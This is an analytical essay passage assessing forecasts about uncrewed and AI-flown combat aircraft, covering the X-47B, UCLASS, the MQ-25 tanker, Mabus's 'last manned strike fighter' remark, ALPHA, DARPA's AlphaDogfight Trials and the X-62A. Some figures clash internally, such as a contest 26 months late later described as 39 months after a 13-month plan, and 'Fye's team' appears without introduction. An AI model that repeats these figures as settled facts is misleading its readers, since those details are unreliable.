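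Ray Mabus, the Secretary of the Navy, watched the landing from the ship and called it a glimpse of the future. He said the operational aircraft "soon to be developed" had the opportunity to "radically change" how carriers deliver combat power, Vinson (2013) reported for the Navy in *X-47B Makes First Arrested Landing at Sea*. His remark is nearly impossible to score because "soon" has no date and an opportunity can go unused.

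Journalists were excited too. Dillow (2013), in *X-47B*, told Fortune readers that the landing was "a defining moment for aviation". According to the headline of Military & Aerospace Electronics' *X-47B unmanned fighter drone lands on carrier* (2013), the landing "ushers in" a new era, but the article's first sentence put that era only "one step closer". The headline was a much bolder forecast than the article, and it wrongly called the X-47B a fighter.

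The Navy's notice to the press was more modest. NAVAIR's *U.S. Navy invites media to discuss historic X-47B landing* described the landing as a first step towards carrier drones that would provide continuous surveillance. This was closer to the Navy's plans in 2013 than talk of fighters was.

Those plans centred on the Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS) programme, whose requirements the Pentagon first approved in 2011. The Navy originally hoped to have the aircraft in service by about 2018. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the plan in September 2013, the Navy intended to spend about $3.7 billion to develop and field between 6 and 24 aircraft by fiscal 2020. Unlike most statements about the X-47B, this forecast specified what would happen, who would do it and by when. It was entirely wrong,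 since nobody ever built a UCLASS aircraft.

### Surveillance or strike

Surveillance and strike, the two S's in UCLASS, require different aircraft designs. A surveillance drone should be cheap and stay in the air for as long as possible, which favours long, thin wings and an efficient engine. A drone that bombs defended targets must be hard to detect on radar, so it needs a body shaped to reduce reflections and room to carry heavy bombs inside, because bombs under the wings reflect radar. Engineers can fairly easily fit a better camera to an existing aircraft, but they can't change its shape much.

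Early plans for UCLASS emphasised strike. In December 2012 the council of senior officers that approves military requirements asked instead for a cheaper aircraft that would mostly watch the ground in places without serious air defences, and carry a light load of bombs. A few of these aircraft would keep watch around the clock, hundreds of miles from the ship.

The Navy had reasons to accept this. Its carriers had no long-endurance surveillance aircraft, and a drone that flew from a ship could hunt terrorists without another country's permission to use a base. The cheaper aircraft also seemed more likely to survive budget cuts. Navy officials argued that they could start with a simple aircraft and add to it later.

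Critics in Congress thought this wasted the X-47B. The most persistent was Randy Forbes, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on sea power. The critics pointed out that China's anti-ship missiles could force carriers to stay so far from the coast that crewed fighters would struggle to reach their targets. A stealthy drone with a very long range could solve that problem, unlike a surveillance drone, and the armed forces already had plenty of land-based surveillance drones.

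Forbes held a hearing on the requirements in July 2014. The witnesses included Robert Martinage, a former acting under secretary of the Navy then at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a think tank, and Shawn Brimley of the Center for a New American Security. Both wanted an aircraft that could strike inside defended airspace, and both worried that a first version with the wrong shape would use up the money for the right one. This was the weakest point in the Navy's promise to add strike later, because stealth is so hard to add to an existing design.

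Congress held back money until the Pentagon had reviewed the requirements, and the Pentagon in turn put off asking companies for final bids. In early 2015 the Navy moved the date the drone would enter service to around 2022 or 2023. That May, Mabus was still defending the Navy's approach and congressional critics were still unsatisfied, according to Breaking Defense's *Mabus Sticks With UCLASS Approach (& Unisex Uniforms); Hill Says, Not Enough* (2015).

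The argument ended in February 2016, when the Pentagon's new budget replaced UCLASS with a tanker drone. The Navy said its F/A-18E/F Super Hornets, the main crewed fighters on carriers, were spending many of their flights refuelling other Super Hornets, and that a drone could take over that work and free the fighters for combat.

A tanker was also a convenient compromise. It needs neither stealth nor bombs, so choosing one ended the dispute over how much of each to buy. It gave Congress some of the extra range it wanted by letting crewed fighters fly further, though it could not carry out strikes itself. The X-47B's engineers had met almost all their targets, but the people who would have paid for its successor could not agree on its purpose.

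### The MQ-25

The Navy chose Boeing in 2018 to build the tanker, the MQ-25 Stingray. The Navy wants it to deliver at least 14,000 pounds of fuel 500 nautical miles from the ship. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, lists surveillance as the aircraft's other mission. The MQ-25 will take off, fly and land under its own software while people on the ship or ashore direct it, so the Navy is making some use of what it learned from the X-47B. But the MQ-25 should not count as an autonomous combat aircraft, because it has no weapons.

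Even this simpler aircraft has run years late:

| Milestone | Earlier plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of a Navy development aircraft | 2021 | Flew on 25 April 2026 |
| Approval to start production | Fiscal 2023 | Came in May 2026 |
| Initial operational capability | 2024 | Planned for February 2029 |

The service date moved from 2024 to 2026, then to 2027, and then to February 2029, according to Defense One's *Navy's drone refueler notches first flight* (2026). Measured from the first of those dates, the aircraft is about five years late. The Congressional Research Service puts the delay at four years, and Army Times (2026) reported a GAO figure of two and a half. The estimates differ mostly because they measure from different earlier schedules. Measuring from the latest official schedule can make almost any late programme's delay look small, which affects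 both forecast scoring and programme audits.

Boeing flew a demonstrator, called T1, in 2019, and T1 has passed fuel to three types of crewed Navy aircraft since 2021. But T1 lacked features of the aircraft the Navy was actually buying, and the first of those flew almost seven years after T1 did. In that test, in Illinois, the new aircraft taxied, took off, responded to commands and landed in about two hours. Satam (2026), in *U.S. Navy's MQ-25A Stingray Unmanned Tanker Completes Second Test Flight*, reported that a second flight had followed by mid-July.

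The Navy approved production less than a month after the first flight. The Pentagon's inspector general had warned in 2023 about starting production before testing was complete, and the GAO repeated the warning in 2026. If tests reveal a fault, Boeing may have to change aircraft it has already begun to build. In September 2026 the Navy nonetheless signed the first production contract, worth $562 million, for three aircraft and parts for three more, with deliveries from 2029 (Seapower Magazine, *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray*, 2026). This brought the number under contract to 14, including test aircraft (D'Urso, *Boeing Awarded LRIP Contract for MQ-25 Stingray*, 2026).

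The Navy seems at risk of missing its February 2029 date for having the aircraft ready for operations. Deliveries from the first production batch only begin that year, and the Navy expects flight tests to continue until September, seven months after the planned date. It could declare a first unit ready with aircraft from the test programme, but it has little time to spare if anything else goes wrong.

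The Pentagon estimates that the whole programme will cost $19.4 billion for 76 aircraft, or about $256 million each. Nine of the aircraft are for testing and development. The GAO's estimate of $218 million per aircraft excludes military construction. Aviation Week reported that building one more aircraft costs $181.6 million, excluding development costs, up from $166.1 million a year earlier. The Navy plans to order three in fiscal 2027, five in 2028 and seven in each of the next three years. With the three already ordered, that would make 32 by fiscal 2031, fewer than half of the 67 it wants for operations.

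Navy photographs showed the old T1 demonstrator aboard the USS Nimitz during a fleet exercise in June 2026, according to D'Urso (2026), *MQ-25 Stingray Demonstrator Seen Embarked on USS Nimitz*. In late October, Boeing was still preparing for trials of precision landing and of flying in the airspace around a carrier, according to Shephard's *US Navy's MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*. The MQ-25 had not yet attempted a carrier landing, more than thirteen years after its predecessor, the X-47B, made one.

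Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* mentions expanded roles for the MQ-25, and Navy officials have told Congress that the tanker is a "pathfinder" for uncrewed aircraft that could fly various missions. UCLASS was also supposed to grow from a modest first version into a more dangerous aircraft.

### "The last manned strike fighter"

Mabus made the boldest forecast of this period on 15 April 2015, a week before the X-47B's refuelling test. He told the Navy League's annual Sea-Air-Space conference near Washington that the F-35 "should be, and almost certainly will be", the last crewed strike fighter that his department would "ever buy or fly". Fox News also quoted his preceding sentence, which said that uncrewed systems, "particularly autonomous ones", had to become normal in more and more areas. He announced a new Navy office for uncrewed systems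 in the same speech.

The wording is narrower than "the end of fighter pilots". A strike fighter can attack targets on the ground or at sea as well as other aircraft, and Mabus was thinking mainly of the bombing. Navy Times' *SECNAV* (2015) explained that pilots would still be needed for dogfights. The forecast also seems to concern only new types of aircraft, because the Navy kept ordering Super Hornets, an older design, for years afterwards and nobody treated this as a refutation.

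Mabus's statement combined a wish ("should be") with a prediction ("will be"), and he was in a position to help make the prediction come true. *Secretary of the Navy and the "Last Manned Strike Fighter"* (Scharre, 2015) accordingly treated the statement as part of a series of Navy initiatives in robotics. The CSBA essay *Will The F-35 Be The Last Manned Fighter Jet?* (Forbes, 2015) judged that Mabus was "likely to be proven correct" on grounds of physics, physiology and cost. It argued that a pilot's skill at tight turns had come to matter less as air combat shifted to long-range missiles, while the human body still limited how hard an aircraft could turn and how long it could stay up.

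These are reasonable arguments for an uncrewed fighter, but they are little help in predicting whether the Navy would buy one. The cost argument has proved the weakest. An MQ-25 costs $181.6 million, considerably more than a new F-35C, the carrier version of the F-35. Small production runs explain part of the difference, but the Navy will not get the savings that come from ordering hundreds of drones if it orders three at a time.

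The Air Force was immediately sceptical. When Breaking Defense (2015) put a version of the claim about the Air Force to Lieutenant General Stephen Hoog, the service's assistant vice chief of staff, he disagreed with "that flat, absolute assertion". He thought the important question was where people would make the decisions, whether or not one of them sat in the cockpit. The Air Force ordered the development of a crewed fighter, the F-47, in March 2025.

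A more immediate problem for Mabus's forecast was that the F-35 could be the last of its kind only if an uncrewed aircraft took over its bombing. The only candidate was UCLASS, which his own Navy was steering towards surveillance. Ten months after the speech, the Pentagon turned UCLASS into a tanker to help crewed fighters fly further.

Meanwhile, the Navy was looking for a replacement for the Super Hornet. In 2012 it asked industry for ideas about an aircraft called F/A-XX, and left open whether it would have a pilot. *Boeing Wins F/A-XX Next Generation Navy Stealth Fighter Contract* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Pentagon tried to freeze the programme. Congress kept it going with $1.69 billion, according to TWZ. On 29 September 2026 the Navy awarded Boeing a development contract worth more than $20 billion.

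The announcement, *Department of War and U.S. Navy Award Boeing Contract for F/A-XX* (2026), calls the aircraft a "strike fighter", the term Mabus used. The contract pays for several test aircraft, and production aircraft are to start replacing Super Hornets in the 2030s. The aircraft will almost certainly have a pilot, since the acting Navy secretary said it would help "the world's best aviators" to "come home safe".

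F/A-XX will also work with loyal wingmen. Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) listed the Navy among the services pursuing them, with the Air Force well ahead. In October 2025 the Navy brought in General Atomics to help design a wingman that can fly from carriers. The Marine Corps, which is also part of the Department of the Navy, picked the company in February 2026 for its own evaluation. This work is still far from putting a squadron into service, and in August 2026 the Congressional Research Service still expected the MQ-25 to be the Navy's first carrier drone. Even if the Navy does field a wingman for F/A-XX, that won't make a forecast of no new crewed strike fighter correct.

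As of December 2026, Mabus's forecast is best rated as likely false. The Navy has signed a contract that pays for crewed test aircraft, which arguably makes the forecast false already. But none of these aircraft has flown, and large development contracts do not always lead to a fleet. In 1988 the Navy ordered the development of the A-12, a crewed stealth bomber for carriers, and the Pentagon cancelled it three years later, before it had flown. The current programme, which the Pentagon recently tried to freeze, could still be cancelled too.

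A production contract for a crewed F/A-XX would prove Mabus's forecast wrong. Read literally, "or fly" would be proved wrong sooner, when a Navy pilot first flies a test aircraft, but a production order is better evidence that the Navy has bought another crewed strike fighter. No single event could prove the forecast right, because "ever" has no end date. If the Pentagon cancelled F/A-XX, a later crewed strike fighter could still prove it wrong.

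Mabus's forecast will probably turn out to be wrong, and the words "almost certainly" would make its score worse. American intelligence agencies use the phrase for probabilities of 95% or more. Mabus was giving a speech and may not have had a number in mind, but a 95% forecast that fails has a Brier score of 0.90, far worse than the 0.25 baseline.

In April 2025, ten years after Mabus spoke, Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly, then the head of the Navy's air warfare division, addressed the same annual conference. He said F/A-XX "could be our last tactical manned fighter" (Losey, 2026, *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy's F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter*). Donnelly was referring to the next fighter after the one Mabus had named, and his "could be" was less certain than Mabus's "almost certainly will be".

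## Simulated dogfights: ALPHA in 2016 and DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials in 2020

Mabus's forecast still allowed for human pilots in dogfights, in which aircraft fight within sight of each other. Five years later, in August 2020, a program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights, and some people concluded that the age of crewed fighters was over. Reporters had written much the same in 2016 about a program called ALPHA, although it did not dogfight.

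### ALPHA and the colonel

Nicholas Ernest, an engineer with a doctorate from the University of Cincinnati, developed ALPHA at his start-up, Psibernetix, in partnership with the Air Force Research Laboratory. ALPHA uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the enemy is far away" can be partly true. An enemy 30 miles off might count as 0.6 "far away" and 0.4 "close". The program applies if-then rules to these values, such as a rule to fire when the chance of a hit is moderate and earlier shots have been accurate.

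Fuzzy logic can require a very large number of rules. Ten inputs with three categories each have 59,049 combinations, and ALPHA took in more than 150 inputs. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes using a "genetic fuzzy tree" to avoid this problem by splitting the task into many small decisions that feed into one another. For example, to judge how much danger an aircraft is in, one set of rules estimates the enemy's effective range from distance and height. Another combines that range with the enemy's direction and rate of turn to produce a figure between 0 and 100%. ALPHA uses this figure to decide when to dodge and when to fire in self-defence. The drawback is that the program can miss ways in which the small decisions affect each other.

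Psibernetix developed some of ALPHA's rules with training software that created many versions of the program, made them fight in a simulator, and bred new versions from the results. The scoring took off points whenever ALPHA's aircraft were in danger, which favored safe wins over lucky ones. The company also put in tactics from expert pilots. The finished program ran on one core of an ordinary processor and could reassess the whole battle every 6.5 milliseconds.

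In the battle that Ernest and Cohen describe, ALPHA controlled four red fighters against two blue ones that started 54 nautical miles away. Both sides fired missiles from beyond visual range. Each blue fighter carried twice as many missiles as a red one, with longer range, and the blue side had the help of a radar plane. ALPHA was given more fighters partly to make up for this. It had to rely on simulated sensors, which were noisy and could fail, and it wasn't given the number of enemy aircraft.

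Gene Lee, a retired US Air Force colonel, flew the blue side. He could easily beat the laboratory's previous program, but he never scored a kill against the mature version of ALPHA, which shot him down every time. He called it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen.

This is decent evidence that a program that needed little computing power could coordinate four aircraft well, but weaker evidence that software could beat fighter pilots. Lee had been an air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters from a radar station or aircraft, although he had also flown in fighter cockpits. He was one of the paper's six authors and had helped to develop ALPHA's tactics. Ernest and Cohen don't say how many fights there were, and they call their results preliminary. ALPHA's main purpose at the time was to give pilots a good opponent to train against.

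The press coverage left out much of this. Discover's *This AI Can Beat a Top Fighter Pilot* described Lee as a fighter pilot and the missile battle as a "dogfight simulator". Digital Trends' *Tactical AI beats a US Air Force colonel in a dogfighting simulation* compared the result with Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess. New Atlas wrote that the "Maverick of tomorrow", a reference to the hero of the film *Top Gun*, would be "made of microchips", and SiliconANGLE ran the headline *Robot apocalypse now one step closer after AI wins combat simulation* (2016). Route Fifty's *When AI goes Top Gun* (2016) was more sober, despite its title, and reported that the team meant ALPHA for simulated missions "for research purposes".

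The developers, Ernest and Cohen, also predicted that teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft "will certainly represent a revolutionary leap" in air power "in the near future". The Air Force is now buying something close to this, but Ernest and Cohen gave no end date and allowed no chance that they were wrong.

Ernest sold Psibernetix to the French arms company Thales in 2019, according to the University of Cincinnati news item *Engadget* (2020). When software beat another human in 2020, Project Ploughshares' *A milestone for military AI?* cited ALPHA as the first program to have defeated a human pilot.

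### DARPA's tournament

DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to prepare for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme that aims to automate air-to-air combat and to get pilots to trust the result. When DARPA (2019) announced the competitors, it said the trials were mainly meant to attract more AI developers to this work. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) ran the event. According to APL's own account, *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), DARPA also wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight and whether a competition would speed up the work.

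DARPA chose eight teams. Two came from large aerospace companies, Lockheed Martin and Boeing's Aurora Flight Sciences, and one from a university, the Georgia Tech Research Institute. The other five were Heron Systems, PhysicsAI, SoarTech, Perspecta Labs and EpiSci. The smallest team was a four-person firm. There was no prize money. Work started at the end of September 2019, and the first trial took place that November, although DARPA's later summary dates it to October. The teams flew a simulated F-15 in that trial and switched to a simulated F-16 starting with the second trial in January 2020. DARPA had planned to hold the final near Las Vegas in March, but held it online on 18–20 August because of the pandemic.

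The early programs flew poorly. Colonel Dan Javorsek, a former F-16 pilot who managed the trials for DARPA, said in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* that many of them flew into the ground or "would just forget about the bad guy altogether". By January, their flying looked like dogfighting.

The only weapon was a gun, and the scoring rule for it was simple. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide that extended from its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

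D = (3000 − d) / 2500

so a hit at 500 feet did five times as much damage as one at 2,500 feet. The cone was only about 105 feet across at its far end. An aircraft lost when its "health" reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

On the first day of the final, the teams fought programs that APL wrote, one of which flew straight and level like a cruise missile. On the second day they fought each other. Heron then beat Aurora by 17 kills to 2 in its semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the championship match. The Maryland company had about 30 employees, according to *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020).

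Heron's program finally faced "Banger", an F-16 pilot from the District of Columbia Air National Guard who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had graduated from the Air Force's advanced course for weapons instructors. He wore a virtual-reality headset and used simulated F-16 controls. The two aircraft started each of the five rounds on equal terms, at varying altitudes. Heron's program usually shot him as they flew towards each other. Banger changed his tactics and survived longer as the rounds went on, but lost all five. In an article for The War Zone, Commander Colin Price, who led a Navy fighter squadron, counted 15 valid gun shots by the program and none by Banger.

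Five rounds against one pilot are a small sample. A program with an 80% chance of winning each round would sweep all five about a third of the time. The shot count of 15 to none is better evidence of a large gap between the program and the pilot, at least under these rules.

Heron had trained its program by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good results. Heron told Janes that it won because it used this method for everything from moving the controls to choosing tactics, while other teams relied more on rules taken from experts. The Aviationist's *Let’s Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) reported that the program had been through 4 billion simulations, equal to at least 12 years of experience. These figures are consistent if the 4 billion were separate decisions made about ten times a second, but not if they were whole dogfights,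 because 12 years contain only about 380 million seconds.

### How Lockheed Martin's agent worked

Lockheed Martin published its method in detail. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe an agent with two levels. On the lower level are three policies. A policy is a trained neural network that takes in the state of the fight and puts out movements of the stick, rudder and throttle, in this case 50 times a second. Each policy could fight a whole battle alone, but each had its own style:

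| Policy | What its training rewarded |
|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent and staying there, where the opponent cannot shake it off |
| Aggressive shooter | Shooting from any direction, with more reward at close range, at the risk of a counter-attack |
| Conservative shooter | Shooting from any direction, with the same reward at every range, and avoiding the enemy's gun at every range |

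A selector, also a trained network, chooses ten times a second which of the three policies flies the aircraft. Lockheed Martin trained the three policies first, for up to a month each, and then froze them while it trained the selector for up to a week. Freezing them made the selector's task easier because the policies did not change as it learned.

The training algorithm looks for the policy that maximises the expected sum, over all time steps, of

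r + αH

where r is the reward at that step, H measures how varied the policy's choice of actions is, and α sets how much that variety is worth. The second term keeps the software experimenting in situations where it has not yet found a clearly good move.

Choosing r is the hard part. The simulator rewarded only damage, and an untrained policy flying at random almost never gets an opponent into a cone two degrees wide, so it could train for a long time without receiving a reward. Pope and colleagues added smaller rewards and penalties, based on advice from fighter pilots, that guided the software towards a shot. The control-zone policy earned points for closing in from behind and lost points for getting so close that it might overshoot. All three policies lost points when the enemy had them in its sights or when they flew too low. The height penalty reached half its full size at 1,300 feet,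 so it discouraged low flying before the policies reached the 1,000-foot limit.

The penalty for pointing away from the opponent explains a lot about how the two shooters fought. It was (θ/180)^(4/9), where θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. The penalty is 0.36 at 18 degrees and still 0.13 at 1.8 degrees. Without the exponent, these figures would be 0.10 and 0.01, leaving little to gain from the last small correction. The penalty also ignores which way the opponent is facing, so the shooters learned to attack head-on as readily as from behind.

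Lockheed Martin trained its software against increasingly difficult opponents, an approach called curriculum learning. The software first fought simple scripted opponents. Once it won more than half of these fights, it faced stronger opponents, including earlier versions of itself and imitations of rival teams' programs. It then fought most often against the opponents it had trouble beating. In all, it trained against thirty opponents besides its current version.

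Across 300 test fights against three computer opponents, the first two-level agent won 157 and lost 105, while the version Lockheed Martin entered won 191 and lost 57. The rest were draws.

The agent also fought a graduate of the weapons instructors' course, whom Pope and colleagues do not name, and won 5–0. It shot from head-on and from the side, and exploited mistakes in which the pilot gave up a good position. Lockheed Martin's program lost heavily to Heron's, which had a different design, yet both beat trained pilots 5–0. This suggests that the outcome didn't depend on a technique unique to Heron's program. But both matches used the same simulator and rules, so an advantage built into them would have helped both programs.

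Pope and colleagues also found that a program could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. The processors seemed to round numbers differently, by about one part in a million, and at 50 decisions a second these differences grew until the aircraft was in a different position. The team solved this by cutting off the extra decimal places. Real sensors have much larger errors than these rounding differences. This was a small example of what the Pentagon's planners had warned about in 2011, software that fails badly on a slightly different problem.

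### Conditions that favoured the software

Complete information was probably the software's largest advantage. The simulator gave each program the opponent's exact position, speed, direction and remaining health fifty times a second. A real aircraft has to work most of this out from radar, cameras and other sensors, which an enemy can evade or jam. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* pointed out that software in a real aircraft would need perfect vision in every direction to know this much. APL tried to reduce the advantage by showing Banger similar information in his headset, but he still had to read it, think and move his hands.

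ALPHA's problem had been more realistic in this respect, because its sensors were noisy and the number of enemies was unknown. The 2020 programs flew a much more detailed model of an aircraft but had far more information about their opponent.

The gun was also unrealistic. Shells take time to arrive, so a real pilot has to aim ahead of a moving target and judge when to fire. In the simulator, damage began as soon as the opponent was in the cone, with no shells or trigger involved, so shooting was a matter of pointing the nose accurately. DARPA's Justin Mock, who commentated on the match, credited Heron's program with "superhuman aiming ability" in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020). Price estimated that a head-on pass gives a pilot about three seconds to line up a shot while trying to avoid a collision, and called it a low-probability shot.

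Each fight was against a single opponent in an identical aircraft, with no missiles. Such fights give a program no training in watching for a second enemy. The Aviationist suggested that the result might have been different against two aircraft or if the fight had started on unequal terms.

The programs' most disputed advantage was that they broke safety rules American pilots must follow in training. Those pilots may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take nearly head-on gun shots. Javorsek confirmed that the programs "routinely" broke both limits, and the Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's program sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Banger had spent years learning to stay within those limits. Before the last round, he said that "the standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working".

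This was arguably not cheating, because training rules exist to keep pilots alive in peacetime and an enemy would not follow them. Javorsek said it was "exactly what we want", since software could explore tactics that people rule out as too risky. But the 500-foot rule is also useful in war, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The simulator had no wreckage. An air force might accept that risk for a cheap drone, but not for an F-16 with someone in it.

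Some of the conditions helped the human. Banger felt none of the force of hard turns, even in the last round, when both aircraft turned for a long time at 9 G, nine times the force of gravity. Price had once endured 9 G for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home and took a nap. The program also had to stay within the F-16's structural limits, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. But pilots also use the feel of the aircraft to fly it, and GTRI, one of the losing teams, noted that pilots don't usually train in virtual reality.

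Two former military pilots quoted in Business Insider's *Former Navy TOPGUN instructor says the AI that defeated a human pilot* thought the contest proved little. John Venable, a former F-16 pilot, called it "gamed to a point where you can't beat it". Guy Snodgrass, the former TOPGUN instructor, said the AI "would have crashed and burned pretty quick" in a real dogfight.

### What the trial was for

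DARPA answered such criticism by saying it had set out to test something narrower. Air forces teach basic manoeuvres first, so Javorsek wanted software to master them before taking on missions such as attacking air defences. He also wanted to win over pilots. Two weeks before the match, in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020), he said the trials were "all about increasing trust in AI", whoever won. Afterwards, in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), he described the program as beating a human "in this limited environment". DeMay and colleagues also concede that the winning programs had "some unrealistic characteristics, such as perfect state information".

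This is a good defence of the trial, because eleven months earlier nobody knew whether these teams could teach software to dogfight at all, and a simple simulator was a cheap and safe way to find out. It is also a reason not to draw large conclusions from the score. The match met only the simulation-win criterion for an "unmanned fighter".

Price's reaction suggests that DARPA partly succeeded in building trust. He was not "scrambling to send out applications for a new job", but he was "certainly ready to invite AI into the cockpit", for instance to help him aim. Accepting such help is still some way from trusting a program to fight alone. A pilot who understood the simulator's limits would first want to see the software cope with bad information.

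### What people predicted in August 2020

The result produced a burst of forecasts, most of them within a week:

| Forecaster | Wording | Date given |
|---|---|---|
| David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director | The tools are "now ready for weapons systems designers" | Immediately |
| Dan Javorsek, DARPA | A program flying the whole aircraft is "still quite a ways off" | About ten years to put even a finished system in a combat jet |
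| Justin Mock, DARPA | "There's a long way to go" | None |
| Guy Snodgrass, former Navy pilot | Uncrewed aircraft that fight their way in and out, "probably sooner than we ever imagined" | None |
| The Aviationist | "Probably decades away from replacing human pilots", but "much closer" to loyal wingmen | Decades |
| Colin Price, Navy squadron commander | There will be "a Navy jet for her to fly", said of his seven-year-old daughter | Her career, but not his grandchildren's |
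| Peter Singer, author and think-tank fellow | The contest "points to machines in more and more roles" | None |

Mock's remark comes from Coffee or Die. He had also called the result "a giant leap", and the two views are compatible. Honey made his statement in a speech that opened the competition, before Heron's program had met Banger, so he was judging the year's work rather than reacting to the 5–0 score. The Center for Public Integrity, however, presented the statement as DARPA's verdict on the contest.

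The optimists and sceptics disagreed less than the headlines suggest. Snodgrass and Venable were among the harshest critics of the match, yet both expected autonomous combat aircraft in the "not-too-distant future". Javorsek had reason to promote the result but gave one of the more cautious estimates, though he also asked whether fighter pilots were "the horse-mounted cavalry of the 21st century". Nobody in the table predicted that crewed fighters would disappear soon. The view that they would was common enough for Jovanovich (2020), in *An Australian Perspective on Alpha Dogfight*, to call it predictable, but she attributed it to people who see AI as a cure for everything.

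Several forecasters expected software to work with pilots rather than replace them. Tim Grayson, who ran the DARPA office responsible for the trials, described a "human-machine symbiosis" in which the software flies the aircraft while the pilot thinks about strategy. Bassler (2020), in *The Future of Air Warfare*, imagined a "virtual second-seater". Neither named an event that would show whether the forecast had come true.

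Journalists were mostly more careful in their articles than in their headlines, as they had been with the X-47B. The Next Web ran the headline *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, but its article told readers not to expect AI to shoot down aircraft "any time soon" and quoted Javorsek's remark that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed".

Price's forecast implies that the Navy will still have crewed fighters in about 2038, when a girl who was seven in 2020 could be flying them. The F/A-XX contract of 2026 makes this likely. His grandchildren might apply in the 2060s or later, so that part of the forecast is too far off to judge.

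Two outlets reported Javorsek's ten-year forecast differently. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he meant the time needed to put a finished system into "a combat fighter jet" such as an F-15 or F-16, which would be about 2030. The Aviationist reported that the systems would need ten years before they were ready to fly a real F-16. The difference affects how accurate the forecast was, because AI software was flying an experimental F-16, the X-62A, less than four years after he made it (Copp, 2024, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard*).

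## The Air Force's 2021 contest date and AI in a real fighter

In June 2020, two months before DARPA's final, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) aimed to fly an autonomous aircraft against a crewed fighter in July 2021. Few forecasts of the decade are as easy to score, because this one named a month, and it failed. Software trained by machine learning first flew a fighter in December 2022 and first fought a human pilot in the air in September 2023, 26 months after the target.

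### A moonshot gets a date

The project was already two years old. In May 2018 Steve Rogers, who led a new AFRL group called Autonomy Capability Team 3, described an 18-month effort on an autonomous fighter as "the big moonshot", according to Inside Defense's *Rapid autonomy development team sets 18-month plan for autonomous fighter jet*. He argued that very good pilots have a couple of thousand hours of experience, while software could have millions. He wanted to start with a "tactical autopilot" that helped a human pilot decide faster in an older jet such as the F-16, and then move to an F-22 or F-35.

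By 2020 the aim was an uncrewed aircraft that could defeat a crewed one. Shanahan doubted the date when he announced it. He said Rogers was "probably going to have a hard time getting to that flight next year", adding "If he does it, great." He also warned that companies had spent billions of dollars on self-driving cars without putting a fully autonomous one on the road. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Test Fighter Drone Against Human Pilot* reported all of this, but its headline left out the doubt. So did the headline of The War Zone's *Manned Fighter To Face Autonomous Drone Next Year In Sci-Fi Movie-Like Showdown*, although the article called the date aspirational and suggested that it might slip again.

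The contest date had probably slipped once already. The War Zone took the 2018 plan to mean a dogfight by the end of 2020, which would make July 2021 seven months late. But 18 months from May 2018 is November 2019, so the slip could have been as long as 20 months. The 2018 plan also may not have promised a dogfight at all, since Inside Defense wrote only that the Air Force wanted to "make headway".

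The War Zone doubted that a one-on-one duel would prove much, and suggested that stealth, range and price might matter more than agility in an uncrewed fighter. Software had already flown F-16s. In a 2017 test called Have Raider II, an F-16 under computer control left its leader on command, flew a simulated mission and rejoined the formation. But that was mostly automation, and the F-16 did not have to fight an opponent.

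### What happened in July 2021

In mid-2021 the Air Force was still preparing the jet that would later fly such a contest. DVIDS, the US military's news service, described the jet's new name, X-62A, and the autonomy tests planned for it. Colonel James Valpiani, who later ran the Air Force Test Pilot School, said that machine learning first controlled a fighter's flight path in December 2022. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reported that the Pentagon called the September 2023 flights the first dogfights between AI and a human pilot in real F-16s. A secret contest in 2021 would be hard to reconcile with either statement.

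The dogfights took place 39 months after Shanahan spoke, three times the planned 13 months. The 30% margin that Fye's team allowed would have added only about four months. The July 2021 date gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, if it is treated as a certain prediction. Shanahan gave no probability for his own view, but any probability below 50% would have scored better than the 0.25 baseline.

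Even the X-62A's flights in September 2023 fulfil the forecast only if it is read generously, because AFRL had wanted an uncrewed aircraft and the X-62A had two people in it.

### From simulation to a full-size jet

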